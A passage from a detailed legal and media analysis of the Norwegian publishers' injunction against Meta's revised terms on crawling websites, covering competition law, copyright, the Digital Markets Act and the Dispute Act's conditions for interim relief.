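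The terms were only one of Fjell-Ljom's reasons for deciding to delete its Facebook page. *Fjell-Ljom sletter Facebook-siden* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that the newspaper also complained of arbitrary censorship and a lack of control over its own posts. Its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, pointed to two other Norwegian newspapers, Selbyggen and Sunnmørsposten, where Meta had removed journalism and blocked reporters' private accounts. Fjell-Ljom also feared that Meta's data collection could endanger the confidentiality of sources. Vold called the decision a fundamental choice of values for a publisher.

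The dates also suggest that Fjell-Ljom had reasons for leaving besides escaping the crawling clause. When it announced its decision, the revised terms were due to start on 20 November. If Meta had kept to that date and Fjell-Ljom had continued using its page until the new year, the paper would have accepted the terms six weeks before leaving.

Fjell-Ljom, a small paper without a large media group's resources, faced the same choice as the applicants and chose to leave. It plans to rely on its website, newsletter and printed paper, and has invited readers to hold their debates in its own comment sections. Its decision is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that publishers cannot leave.

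Its example is less useful for judging what a publisher loses by leaving. The page will exist until the end of December, so nobody can yet compare the paper's readership or subscription sales before and after. Vold also justified the decision on principle and did not predict that it would be painless.

A paper like Fjell-Ljom probably has less to lose than most. In MBL's survey, 54% named following events in their own area as an important reason to subscribe, more than any other reason. Someone in Røros who wants news about Røros has few other sources and probably knows where to find the local paper. VG and Dagbladet compete with each other and with much else online for readers who could just as easily go elsewhere. Fjell-Ljom also does not have NRK's obligation to reach people.

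Of the applicants, NTB comes closest to working without Meta, but it is a news agency that sells to other media rather than to readers, so its experience does not show whether a newspaper can prosper without the platforms.

Leaving together would be less risky for publishers than leaving alone. If one national paper leaves, readers who stay on Facebook can follow its competitors instead. Trampe suggests that Norwegian media build a joint service where people can find links to articles and discuss them, and then withdraw all their content from Meta's platforms. But the publishers would first have to build the service and persuade the public to use it, which they could not have done in the few weeks before the terms were due.

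### The three demands

MBL demands a third option, in which a publisher can refuse Meta's revised terms and keep its account. EconoTimes reports these demands most fully, relying on a statement from Amedia.

A contractual commitment to respect robots.txt is the smallest of the three concessions, since Meta already says that website owners can use the file. Its main effect would be to let a newspaper post on Facebook while keeping Meta's crawlers away from its articles.

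The demand would solve only part of the problem. A robots.txt rule that admits Meta's advertising crawler does not limit what Meta may do with the pages it collects, so the publishers also needed a rule on how Meta could use them.

Meta would have to negotiate a separate, voluntary and paid agreement with each media company. Colliander describes this as a demand about AI training, while EconoTimes' version also covers AI services. The difference matters because a chatbot can look up a news story and summarise it in an answer without the underlying model being trained on it.

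Under its partnership with OpenAI, Schibsted licenses its journalism to one company for use in ChatGPT and gets something in return. Meta's clause would have covered whole websites, for a loosely defined range of products, without payment.

The two arrangements also differ in what happens to a publisher that refuses. If Schibsted had turned OpenAI down, it would have lost the deal but hardly any existing readers, since Chartbeat found that AI chatbots supply less than 1% of page views in its network. A publisher that turned Meta down would have lost its account, along with followers it may have spent more than a decade gathering.

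The OpenAI partnership is a less helpful model for the details. Colliander does not give the price or say whether OpenAI may train on the articles. Schibsted is also a large group with several well-known titles, and a local paper such as Hordaland Folkeblad could hardly expect the same attention from an AI company. Requiring individual agreements would give small publishers the right to refuse but would not guarantee them an offer. Meta could also decide that Norwegian journalism was not worth the price.

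The promise not to penalize publishers for refusing covers both reach and access to the platforms. Without it, the other two promises would be worth much less. Meta could respect a newspaper's robots.txt file but show its posts to fewer people, and the newspaper might soon feel compelled to change the file.

A recent case shows how easily Meta can restrict a publisher's access. On 12 October, Silvola (2026) reported in *Facebook innfører kvote* that the farming magazine Bedre gardsdrift could share only two links a month on Facebook. Unlimited sharing would cost it 4,999 kroner a month under a new subscription called Meta One. News media are reportedly exempt, so the magazine's quota may be a mistake. Nothing suggests that Meta was punishing the magazine, but it could use the same kind of quota to punish a publisher.

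The promise would be hard to enforce. Traffic from Facebook rises and falls for many reasons, and a newspaper that lost a third of that traffic after opting out could not tell from its own statistics whether Meta had penalised it or changed the algorithm for everyone. It would have to compare its figures with those of similar newspapers that had accepted. MBL could collect these figures from its members, but only Meta knows how its systems rank each publisher's posts.

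## On what law does the case rest?

The applicants say the case rests on competition law. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, MBL's chair, told Tomter and Aasen that Meta was abusing a dominant position and hindering the spread of journalism to the Norwegian public. NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, called Meta's conduct and terms a clear breach of competition law. *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* (2026), a report from the Swedish news agency TT published by Dagens PS, gives the same ground and reports that the terms are on hold until a court has examined whether they are an abuse of dominance. The sentence ABC Nyheter quotes from the order is broader and refers only to whether the change is lawful.

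Norwegian law prohibits abuse of dominance in two places, and the case almost certainly rests on one or both of them, though neither Vindfeld nor Nyhus cited a section number. Their statements also don't define a market or specify the kind of abuse. On those points, we can describe the arguments the law allows each side, but the parties may have argued differently in court.

### The prohibition

Section 11 of the Norwegian Competition Act (*konkurranseloven*) forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Article 54 of the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement prohibits the same conduct when it may affect trade between the participating countries. Its wording follows Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so Norwegian courts give considerable weight to judgments of the EU Court of Justice. Because the main part of the EEA Agreement is also Norwegian law, a newspaper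 can rely on Article 54 in Oslo District Court. The effect on trade should be easy to show, because an Irish company planned to impose the terms on businesses in many countries.

Both provisions allow a company to be dominant but prohibit it from abusing that position. One example of abuse they give is imposing unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions. Another is making a contract depend on supplementary obligations that have no connection with its subject, either by their nature or by commercial custom. A clause that requires a newspaper to open its website in order to keep a Facebook page could fit both examples.

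The Norwegian Competition Authority can investigate suspected abuse of a dominant position and impose fines, but a business harmed by such conduct can also go to court itself. The business must then define the market and show that the other company dominates it and that the conduct is abusive. The other company can respond that its conduct was objectively justified.

Relying on competition law may also have made it easier to sue an Irish company in Oslo. In *Wikingerhof v Booking.com* (2020), a German hotel complained that the booking site had used its dominance to impose unfair terms. The EU Court of Justice treated this as a claim about a wrongful act rather than a contractual claim, even though the parties had a contract. Courts in the place where the harm occurs can generally hear such claims. Norway applies similar rules under the Lugano Convention, a treaty on which country's courts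 may hear a case. A contract clause choosing another country's courts could complicate matters, but neither side has raised the issue in its public statements.

### Is Meta dominant, and in what market?

In competition law, a market consists of the services within a geographical area that customers regard as reasonable substitutes for one another. A company is dominant if it can act to a considerable extent independently of its competitors and customers. The publishers would want the market defined narrowly, while Meta would want it defined broadly.

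The publishers could propose a market for personal social networks, which people use mainly to keep in touch with friends and family. European authorities have already found Meta dominant in that market. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, calculated that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of such networks in Germany. In November 2024 the European Commission found that Meta dominated a market for personal social networks covering at least the EEA, and fined it 798 million euros for abuses connected with Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission's decision concerned other conduct and an earlier period, so an Oslo court would have to assess the present situation for itself, but the publishers would have a strong starting point.

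Meta's best answer is that people now use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube. This argument succeeded in the United States in November 2025, when James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, included TikTok and YouTube in the market and ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. American monopoly law differs from the European rules on dominance, but how people spend their time is relevant to both.

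It is less clear that a market defined by what private users do is the right one for a dispute with newspapers. A newspaper wants to reach readers, which it can also do through its own website, an app, newsletters, search engines and other social networks. If all of these belong to one market, Meta's market position looks much weaker. MBL's own survey, in which 26% of adults used Facebook daily for news, would help Meta here.

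The publishers could reply that these channels do not reach the same people at the same times. A newspaper cannot contact its Facebook followers by posting on TikTok, and only Meta can give it access to Facebook's users. On this view, each very large network is a separate gateway, even if its users also use other apps. The 26% figure would then be irrelevant, because it measures how many adults use Facebook for news, not Meta's share of social networking.

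Meta can set the same terms for newspapers and hairdressers without negotiating with either, which also suggests that it has little to fear from individual customers. Meta could reply that it postponed the terms when customers protested. But regulators had also become involved by then, so Meta may have been yielding to them and may still be able to ignore its customers.

The publishers probably have the better argument on whether Meta is dominant in social networking in Norway. It is less certain that newspapers are Meta's customers in that same market, and this question could decide the main action.

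### Is the crawling clause an unfair condition?

In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), the EU Court of Justice held that a dominant copyright society can abuse its position by imposing obligations that are not absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly restrict members' freedom to exercise their copyright. SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for composers and authors, required its members to assign all their present and future rights to it. The Court also recognised that the society needed enough rights to negotiate effectively with large users of music, such as broadcasters.

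This test would compare the permission in Meta's revised terms with what a business account requires. Meta needs the right to display a post that a newspaper uploads. To show a preview of a link, it also has to fetch a headline and picture from the linked page, and it may need to check the page for fraud or malicious software. None of this requires the newspaper's archive, regular copies of every article or a login to the site. The publishers could therefore argue that the clause gives Meta far more than it needs to provide the service.

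The exchange is also uneven. A hairdresser with a three-page website and a newspaper with a million articles would get the same account, but the newspaper would give Meta material that AI companies pay for. Since the terms do not tie how much material Meta may take to what the account holder gets in return, the publishers could argue that the condition is unfair even if some crawling is reasonable.

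Meta can point to important differences from SABAM. The composers transferred their rights, while the publishers would keep theirs and could still license their articles to OpenAI or anyone else. SABAM managed its members' rights on their behalf, whereas Meta runs a commercial platform and charges nothing for a basic account. Meta could describe the right to use information from websites as part of what it receives in exchange for the service. After the edit of 16 October, that right covers only advertising and business products, and Meta says publishers can still use robots.txt to block its crawlers.

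The last point would be stronger if the promise were in the contract. If Meta intends to honour robots.txt, the terms give it a broader permission than it plans to use, and it is hard to see why a business account should require the extra permission. A court could still decide that the clause is just poorly drafted and that the parties can resolve the problem by interpreting it narrowly.

### Does the clause add an unrelated obligation?

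The American law professor Benjamin Sobel compared the arrangement to tying. The usual tying case involves two products, as when the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by supplying Windows only together with its media player. Meta would have made publishers supply something to it rather than take another product from it, so the example of supplementary obligations describes the arrangement better.

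The parties would then disagree about whether website crawling is connected with the subject of the contract. Meta could argue that it is, because information about a business helps Meta recommend that business's posts and advertisements. The earlier Self-Serve Ad Terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, so the practice also has some basis in commercial custom.

This argument is fair for a shop that pays to advertise its goods. It is much weaker for a newspaper that only manages a page, because Meta can distribute the newspaper's posts without copying the articles that the newspaper's editors chose not to post. It is weaker still for the addresses of websites that the account holder does not own.

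### Could the terms harm competition?

A dominant company can commit an abuse by imposing unfair conditions, which harm the companies that have to accept them, or by shutting out competitors. Vindfeld's warning that Meta would build AI services that compete with the publishers comes close to a claim of the second kind. The publishers would be both Meta's customers and its competitors. If they had to give their articles to a competitor for free, they would have less reason to invest in new ones.

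The Commission's decision on Facebook Marketplace dealt partly with a similar problem. Rival classified advertising services bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's terms let it use data from those advertisements to benefit Marketplace. The Commission considered this an unfair trading condition. A publisher could argue that Meta was again using a contract with its business customers to acquire material that would help it compete with them.

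Meta's terms could harm competition in AI as well as the publishers' income, although nobody involved in the Norwegian case seems to have publicly raised the effect on AI competition. Colliander mentions that several of the publishers have paid agreements with AI companies. If Meta could get the same journalism without paying because publishers need Facebook, it would have an advantage over AI developers that do not own a social network.

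Meta would reply that both arguments depend on uses the edited clause no longer permits. A tool that helps a restaurant write an advertisement does not compete with Aftenposten. Meta also has strong competitors in AI, and the applicants would have to show that access to news articles could make a real difference to that competition. The answer depends partly on what "business products" means, which the terms leave open. On the present evidence, unfair conditions seem a safer ground for the publishers than harm to competition.

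### Can Meta justify the clause?

A dominant company can defend otherwise abusive conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary, or that its benefits outweighed the harm to competition and could not have been achieved in a less restrictive way. The company has to provide the evidence for this defence.

Meta can offer a sensible purpose, since it needs accurate information about the goods it recommends from online shops. It could add that rules on crawling are easier to find in one document.

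But the clause goes well beyond this purpose. Meta could have limited it to product pages, excluded news sites, required website owners to register the pages they wanted crawled, or kept the rule in the terms for advertisers. Meta would have to explain why these alternatives would not work. It might answer partly that separate rules for different customers are costly to maintain, but it already has separate terms for several of its advertising services.

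The justification is therefore the weakest part of Meta's likely defence. Meta would not need a justification, however, if the publishers failed to prove dominance or if the court read the clause so narrowly that it put no real burden on them.

### *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*

The leading European judgment on dominance and consent to Meta's terms comes from a dispute about private users. Meta collects information about what people do outside Facebook, including on websites that use its "Like" button or its advertising tools. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from requiring Facebook users in Germany to let it combine this information with their accounts. The authority considered the requirement an abuse, because users could refuse it only by giving up Facebook.

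Meta appealed, and a court in Düsseldorf referred several questions to the EU Court of Justice. On 4 July 2023, the Court held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company's terms comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, if this is necessary to decide whether the terms are an abuse. The authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities when it does so.

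The Court held that a company's dominance does not automatically make users' consent invalid, but is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, since it can create a clear imbalance between them and the company. The company has to prove that the consent was valid. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the contract does not require and still use the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service without that processing.

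The Norwegian case is similar. In both, Meta used access to its own service to obtain rights over material from elsewhere on the web, and people who objected had to leave. In a press release quoted by Dagens PS, Johan Taubert, the head of Sweden's newspaper publishers' association, said that Meta's strength makes it hard for publishers to refuse without risking traffic, readers and subscription sales.

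The analogy fails because the GDPR and contract law treat consent differently. The GDPR protects living people and requires their consent to be freely given. A newspaper company has no such protection for its articles. Ordinary contract law generally holds businesses to terms they have accepted, even terms they disliked and had little power to negotiate. The publishers therefore cannot simply take the Court's rule about refusing individual kinds of data processing and apply it to their websites.

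The Bundeskartellamt could also measure Meta's terms against a separate law, the GDPR. Copyright is the closest equivalent for publishers, but a broad licence does not in itself infringe copyright, because an owner may let someone else use a work free of charge. To show that demanding such a licence is unlawful, the publishers would have to rely on competition law's own standard of fairness, as in the SABAM case. In its 2023 judgment, the Court explained the law and left the German courts to apply it, without deciding that Meta had abused its dominance.

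A June 2020 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice offers publishers a somewhat better analogy. The court was deciding whether the Bundeskartellamt's prohibition should apply during Meta's appeal. It had no serious doubt that Meta was abusing a dominant position, because users could not choose between a service personalised with data from across the web and one based only on what they shared on Facebook. It did not base this conclusion on a breach of the GDPR. A newspaper could ask for the same choice, letting Meta use the videos and text it posts while keeping the rest of its website outside the contract.

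Even this comparison is limited, because the German court's decision was provisional, applied German competition law, and concerned individuals' control over their personal information. A newspaper's control over its archive is mainly a commercial interest, although editorial independence is also at stake. Meta withdrew its appeal in 2024 after giving users more control over how it combines their data, so the German courts never gave a final ruling on the alleged abuse.

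An Oslo court could still use the German dispute to support the limited point that clicking "accept", or continuing to post, does not show that a dominant company's terms are fair. If the court also borrowed the idea of an equivalent alternative, Meta might be able to comply by selling business accounts without the crawling clause. This would fall short of MBL's demand that publishers suffer no penalty for refusing.

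### What copyright adds

Copyright is not among the applicants' publicly stated legal grounds, though it explains much of what they stood to lose. Section 3 of the Norwegian Copyright Act (*åndsverkloven*) gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, whether permanently or temporarily. A crawler that downloads an article makes a copy, and anyone who stores that copy needs permission or a statutory exception. The act has an exception for some temporary technical copies, such as those a browser makes to display a page, but this would be difficult to extend to a stored collection of articles.

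Copyright protects how a journalist has written a story, not the facts in it. An AI service that reports in its own words that a council has closed a school does not necessarily infringe the local paper's copyright. But the earlier copying of the article can infringe, even if nobody sees the copied text. The right to copy is therefore especially important to publishers negotiating with AI companies.

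Norwegian publishers have used the act directly against companies that reuse their articles. Dagens Næringsliv sued Retriever, a company that monitors the media for its clients, alleging breaches of the Copyright Act, the Marketing Control Act, the Trademarks Act and the newspaper's own terms of use. Oslo District Court decided the case in December 2020 (Oslo tingrett, 2020). That case concerned a service Retriever already supplied, whereas the ten applicants went to court before Meta's revised terms took effect, when there had been no copying under them. Competition law suited the applicants better because it let them challenge the demand for permission itself.

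In the EU, the 2019 directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and other data to find patterns and similar information. Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material that is publicly available online, the owner should do this in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. Owners commonly use robots.txt, and they can also put a reservation in a website's metadata or terms of use. Lawyers disagree about how far the exception covers the training of generative AI.

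Several Dutch news publishers had used a robots.txt file to exclude certain named AI crawlers. In October 2024 a court in Amsterdam held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome, a news monitoring company whose crawler the file did not name. A Norwegian publisher relying on the same rule would therefore be wise to write its reservation broadly and repeat it in its terms of use.

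Publishers could undermine their reservation of rights by accepting Meta's revised terms. A publisher that has properly reserved its rights, as the directive expressly allows, can tell Meta to negotiate a licence before mining its articles. If the publisher has also accepted the revised terms, Meta can answer that the crawling clause already gives it a licence, at least for advertising and business products.

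An EU directive takes effect in Norway only after the EEA countries add it to the EEA Agreement and Norway then changes its own law. EU members had until June 2021 to introduce the 2019 rules, but Norway had not done so by mid-2025. Unless it has done so since, Norwegian law has no general exception for text and data mining. Meta would then need permission to copy articles in Norway for AI training, even if the publisher had no robots.txt file.

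This gap helps Norwegian publishers less than it seems, because copyright law is territorial and the relevant rules depend heavily on where the copying takes place. Meta has a large data centre in Luleå in northern Sweden, and Sweden has introduced the exception. If Meta copied Norwegian articles there, it could invoke Swedish law, and for copies made in the United States it could argue fair use. The publishers might then spend years arguing about where the servers are and what foreign exceptions cover. Meta could avoid much of that argument with the permission in the revised terms.

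Copyright strengthens the competition case because it shows that Meta was asking for something of legal and commercial value, which publishers may normally withhold or sell.

### Does the Digital Markets Act apply in Norway?

Publishers in the EU may also be able to complain under the Digital Markets Act, an EU regulation that imposes special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission designated Meta a gatekeeper in September 2023 for services including Facebook and Instagram. Article 6(12) requires a gatekeeper to offer business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access to its designated social networks. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback* that European publishing organizations wrote jointly to the Commission to raise concerns under the act.

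The act's great advantage for a complainant is that the Commission has already designated the gatekeeper, so the complainant does not have to define a market and prove dominance in every dispute. The complainant would still have to show that the crawling clause made the conditions of access unfair or unreasonable, and Meta could make many of the same arguments about free accounts and useful product information.

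Norway belongs to the single market, but the Digital Markets Act, like the copyright directive, must enter the EEA Agreement and then Norwegian law before it applies there. Neither step had happened by mid-2025. The Digital Services Act, a related EU regulation on illegal content and the responsibilities of online platforms, was still not Norwegian law when Trampe wrote about the case on 31 October 2026. He noted that an EU e-commerce directive from 2000 still largely governed Meta's conduct in Norway. The applicants have not publicly invoked the Digital Markets Act and most likely had to do without it.

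In practice, a Norwegian newspaper had to take the harder route of proving dominance. Some applicants have more options abroad. Schibsted's Swedish newspapers, Aftonbladet and Svenska Dagbladet, could ask the Commission to enforce the act in Sweden, where it applies. A decision against Meta there would not bind the company in Norway, but Meta might prefer to change its terms throughout Europe rather than keep less favourable ones for Norwegian businesses.

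According to Abu-Fadel, the German competition lawyer Thomas Höppner considered the terms a potential case for interim measures under European competition law. His assessment did not depend on the Digital Markets Act. The traditional prohibition takes longer to apply than the Act, and breaches are harder to prove, but it is fully in force in Norway, and a Norwegian court can act on it without waiting for a decision from Brussels.

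## What did Oslo District Court order, and on what test?

Deciding whether the revised terms break competition law could take years, and Meta planned to introduce them on 20 November. Whether a court could stop them in the meantime depended on another statute, the Dispute Act (*tvisteloven*) of 2005, which governs civil cases in Norway.

The act offers two kinds of temporary protection. *Midlertidig sikring*, a guide from the Norwegian courts (Norges domstoler), explains that an attachment (*arrest*) secures a claim for money, for instance by freezing a bank account. A preliminary injunction secures other claims, such as by forbidding someone to sell copied products. The publishers wanted Meta to leave their contracts unchanged, so they needed an injunction.

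### The three conditions

An applicant must first show that it probably has the claim it wants to protect. According to *Interim relief proceedings*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The publishers' claim was that Meta would break the law by applying the revised terms to them.

The applicant also needs a *sikringsgrunn*, a reason to secure the claim before an ordinary trial. *HR-2025-677-A* (2025), a Supreme Court of Norway order in a dispute over three North Sea petroleum fields, quotes the two alternatives in section 34-1 of the act. The first applies when the defendant's conduct would otherwise make the claim considerably harder to pursue or enforce. The second applies when the parties disagree about a legal question and need a temporary arrangement to avert considerable loss or inconvenience.

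Finally, the court must refuse the injunction if the harm to the defendant would be clearly disproportionate to the applicant's interest in getting it. Because the disproportion must be clear, the court can still grant an injunction that harms the defendant somewhat more than it benefits the applicant.

Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee an injunction, because section 34-1 provides only that a court "may" grant one. In the petroleum case, Greenpeace Nordic and the youth organization Natur og Ungdom argued that "may" meant "must". The Supreme Court disagreed, but quoted a textbook by Inge Lorange Backer, who writes that applicants who meet the conditions generally succeed.

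### When can a court decide without a hearing?

A court normally summons both sides to an oral hearing before it decides. Section 32-7 lets it skip the hearing if there is *fare ved opphold* (danger in delay). A typical case is a debtor about to ship disputed goods out of the country. The defendant can then demand a hearing under section 32-8, and the same court must reconsider the matter.

Danger in delay can also lower the standard of proof. The Supreme Court explained in a 2018 decision that section 34-2 allows an injunction in such cases even if the applicant has not shown that its claim is probable. An applicant with only a day or two to act may not have time to gather the evidence.

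| | Ordinary rule | Where there is danger in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Oral hearing | Before the decision | The court may decide first, and the defendant can demand a hearing later |
| The applicant's claim | Must be probable | Need not be probable |
| Reason to secure the claim now | Required | Required |
| Harm to the defendant | Must not be clearly disproportionate | Must not be clearly disproportionate |

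A court can use one of these exceptions without the other. For example, it may decide without a hearing but still find the claim probable on the applicant's written evidence.

### What did the applicants risk?

Under the Dispute Act, an applicant whose underlying claim proves unfounded must compensate the defendant for the loss the injunction caused, as the Norwegian law firm Thommessen explains in *Interim remedies*. The liability is strict, so it applies even if the applicant acted in good faith and a judge agreed with it at the time.

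If a final judgment finds the revised terms lawful, and Meta proves that it would have earned, say, 20 million kroner from them in Norway while the injunction was in force, the applicants would owe Meta that amount. Thommessen warns that the liability can be substantial when an injunction stops a company from carrying out business activities.

The risk looks smaller in this case. Meta would have to show that the injunction caused its loss, but it paused the terms everywhere, including in countries where no court had ordered it to. The publishers could therefore argue that Meta would have paused them anyway. Meta could reply that the Norwegian order was one of its reasons, but it has not said so publicly. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Meta paused the terms because it wanted to consult the industry.

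The court can require an applicant to provide security for this possible liability, usually a bank guarantee, before the injunction takes effect. It can also set a deadline for starting the main action, and the injunction lapses if the applicant misses it. Skipperø and Dagens PS mention neither security nor a deadline in their reports of the Meta order. The ten applicants include the state broadcaster and several large media groups, so a court would have had little reason to doubt that they could pay.

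The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. Meta has to pay 1.2 million kroner, or 120,000 kroner per applicant if they share it equally. This money goes toward their legal expenses and is not compensation for anything Meta did to their articles.

### What does the order forbid?

In the sentence ABC Nyheter quotes, the order covers a "change of Meta's commercial terms" and does not single out the crawling clause. Meta therefore also cannot introduce the other revised terms, such as the rules on Business Agents or the broader rights to content that businesses post.

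Meta could try to get around this by removing the crawling clause and introducing the rest. The more natural reading of the order is that "the change" means the version the publishers brought before the court, so new terms without crawling would fall outside it. The publishers might object that the order covers any change to the Commercial Terms, so a cautious company would ask them or the court first.

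The order concerns a contract and does not forbid crawling. Meta's crawlers may visit Norwegian news sites as they did before 28 October, subject to copyright law and any earlier agreements. A newspaper that advertises with Meta is probably still bound by the crawling rules in the Self-Serve Ad Terms, which the sentence in the order does not mention.

### How long does it last?

The injunction lasts until the courts have finally decided whether the change is lawful. If the publishers win the main action in the District Court and Meta appeals, the injunction continues because the decision is not yet final. The case could go to the Court of Appeal and then, if the Supreme Court agrees to hear it, to the Supreme Court.

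The petroleum case shows how long this can take. The environmental organizations sued in June 2023 and won in Oslo District Court in January 2024. That July the Court of Appeal suspended the main case to ask the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, for an advisory opinion. In April 2025 the main case was still undecided. A referral to the EFTA Court could also delay a dispute over Meta's terms, because it would involve Article 54 of the EEA Agreement.

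An injunction can also end long before the main action does. In January 2024 Oslo District Court barred the Norwegian state from making further decisions based on its approvals of the three fields until the courts had finally determined whether the approvals were valid. The Meta order has nearly the same wording. By March an appeal judge had postponed enforcement, and in October the Court of Appeal refused the injunction. The words "until finally decided" therefore set the maximum duration of an injunction, which can still be overturned on appeal before then.

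Under section 34-5, a defendant can also ask the court to lift an injunction because of new evidence or changed circumstances. The parties can also settle. If Meta permanently dropped the crawling clause, or agreed to MBL's three demands, the injunction would no longer be needed.

### The court's reasons

Skipperø and Dagens PS both give loss of control as a reason for the decision. According to Dagens PS, the court wrote that the media companies risk losing control of "editorial content built up over many years". Skipperø also attributes this reason to the court itself, so it does not seem to be just a summary of the applicants' arguments.

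This reason falls under the second condition and fits both alternatives in section 34-1. If Meta copied a newspaper's archive before the main action ended, a later ruling that the terms were unlawful would be hard to enforce. The court could order Meta to delete the copies, but the newspaper would have trouble finding them. If Meta had also used the articles to train a model, deleting the copies would not remove their effect on the model.

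The second alternative concerns considerable loss or inconvenience, and money would be a poor remedy here. The publishers would have to estimate what an archive is worth when a company takes it without negotiating. Some of them have paid agreements with AI companies, which a court could use for comparison. But if a publisher wants to refuse an AI company altogether, a licence fee does not restore its ability to refuse.

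The court evidently did not think Meta's public assurances about crawling and robots.txt removed the risk, although the publishers would have lost nothing by waiting for the main action if those assurances held. For a court assessing future risk, it is enough that the contract would let Meta take the archives and that the damage would be hard to repair. The court does not have to find that Meta would actually take them.

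Meta's public statements also weaken its position on proportionality. If nothing will change, as Meta says, it is hard to explain why a delay would harm the company. Meta had already moved the date by three weeks on its own initiative, and it had operated under the old terms since March 2024. Its strongest argument would probably have been the inconvenience of keeping separate terms for Norway. That is a real burden for a company with standard contracts, but it is small compared with what was at stake in the petroleum case, where the planned investment in one field, Yggdrasil, was over 115 billion kroner.

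The court's view of the remaining condition, the publishers' claim, matters most for the main action, but the reports contain very little about it. They do not quote the court on the definition of the market, Meta's dominance or why the terms might be unfair. If the court followed the ordinary rule, it must have found it more likely than not that the terms were unlawful, but it need not have gone that far if it relied on danger in delay. The result is the same either way, but the publishers could infer much about their chances only if the court applied the ordinary rule.

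### Was Meta heard?

Neither Skipperø nor Dagens PS mentions a hearing or any argument from Meta's lawyers, and the dates suggest that there was no ordinary hearing. Meta's company in Dublin would have had a day or two between the request and the order to find Norwegian lawyers, read the evidence and prepare a defence on a difficult question of competition law.

The revised terms were not due for another three weeks, so it is hard to see why the court could not wait. A hearing in the first half of November would have left time for a decision before the 20th. The court may have thought that businesses needed to know well in advance which contract would apply, since a publisher that wanted to leave Facebook would need time to prepare. It may also have noticed that Meta had already changed the date once and could change it again.

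Alternatively, Meta may have received the request and put up little resistance. It postponed the terms indefinitely on the same day, and if it had already decided to wait, it had little to lose from a court order to do so. The costs award fits either explanation, because the losing party can be ordered to pay whether or not it fought hard. The court seems more likely to have decided without a full hearing than after a real contest.

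If the court did not hear Meta before making the order, the publishers could still rely on it in Norway but might be unable to enforce it in Ireland. In *Denilauler v Couchet Frères* (1980), the EU Court of Justice held that the European rules on enforcing judgments across borders do not cover provisional measures that a court orders without first summoning the defendant. The Lugano Convention, which connects Norway to that system, has similar rules. The publishers have not needed to enforce the order in Ireland, since Meta stopped the terms itself.

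### Whom does the order protect?

Read literally, the quoted sentence forbids Meta's Irish company from changing the Commercial Terms for anyone, not just the ten applicants. That would include businesses outside the media industry and even outside Norway.

The court is very unlikely to have meant its order to cover businesses outside Norway. If it had jurisdiction because the harm would occur in Norway, it would normally deal only with harm there. It is less clear whether the order covered Norwegian businesses that were not applicants. A civil court decides disputes between the parties before it, and a business that took no part in the case cannot ordinarily enforce the result. On this view, Meta could have introduced the revised terms for every Norwegian business except the applicants.

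Skipperø's link to NRK's report describes the order as a temporary stop "for norske mediehus" (for Norwegian media companies). This suggests a narrower reading than the literal one, but a few words in a link are weak evidence. EconoTimes, in its report on the order, repeats MBL's statement that the terms could affect every Norwegian business with a Facebook or Instagram page. That statement is about the reach of the terms and does not show that the order protects all those businesses.

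It is somewhat unclear which newspapers the order protects. Skipperø names VG among those that went to court, whereas NRK lists its owner, Schibsted, as an applicant. Large media groups often run each newspaper through a separate company with its own Facebook page. If only the parent company was a party, Meta could argue that the newspaper was not. A court would probably give this argument little weight, since the applicants' whole case concerned the newspapers' content. A paper outside these groups, such as Fjell-Ljom, would have a weaker claim to protection.

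On the most defensible reading, the applicants can certainly enforce the order, but other Norwegian businesses benefit from it only as long as Meta treats them all the same. Meta had good practical reasons to do so, because it would otherwise have had to sort Norwegian accounts by owner and show different terms to competing newspapers.

### Did the postponement make the case less urgent?

The German competition lawyer Thomas Höppner suggested that Meta might have moved the terms to 20 November to make an injunction less likely. His suggestion raises two questions about urgency: whether the applicants waited too long, and whether the harm was imminent enough.

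Höppner's point about waiting is especially important in Germany, his own country, where courts often consider a matter not urgent if the applicant has known about it for more than a month or two. A postponement can therefore tempt publishers to keep negotiating until it is too late to ask for an injunction. The Norwegian Dispute Act has no such fixed period, though a long wait can still make it harder to convince a judge that the applicant needs protection now. The ten Norwegian companies went to court less than two weeks after Nieman Lab's report of 15 October drew wide attention to the terms, which would probably have been fast enough in Germany too.

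The move to 20 November did little to reduce the need for an injunction, because the publishers could not have finished a main action in either three days or three weeks. It should have affected the procedure more, because it gave the court time to hear Meta. Meta may have hoped that the new date would protect it, but the court seems to have granted the injunction without a full hearing.

Meta would have had a better argument if it had postponed the change indefinitely. On the day of the order, Stone wrote on X that Meta would not change its policy without a full consultation. EconoTimes reports that he said the talks could continue past 20 November while the existing terms stayed in force. If Meta had announced this a week earlier, it could have told the court that there was no planned change to stop.

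The publishers would have answered that Meta had promised only to consult them, not to drop the clause. Meta could end the consultation at any time and set a new date at short notice. Since businesses accept new terms by continuing to use their accounts, the publishers would then have had to hurry back to court. This seems a good reason to want an injunction even though Meta said it would wait, but a judge might reasonably have told them to return once Meta had set a date.

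### What does the injunction not decide?

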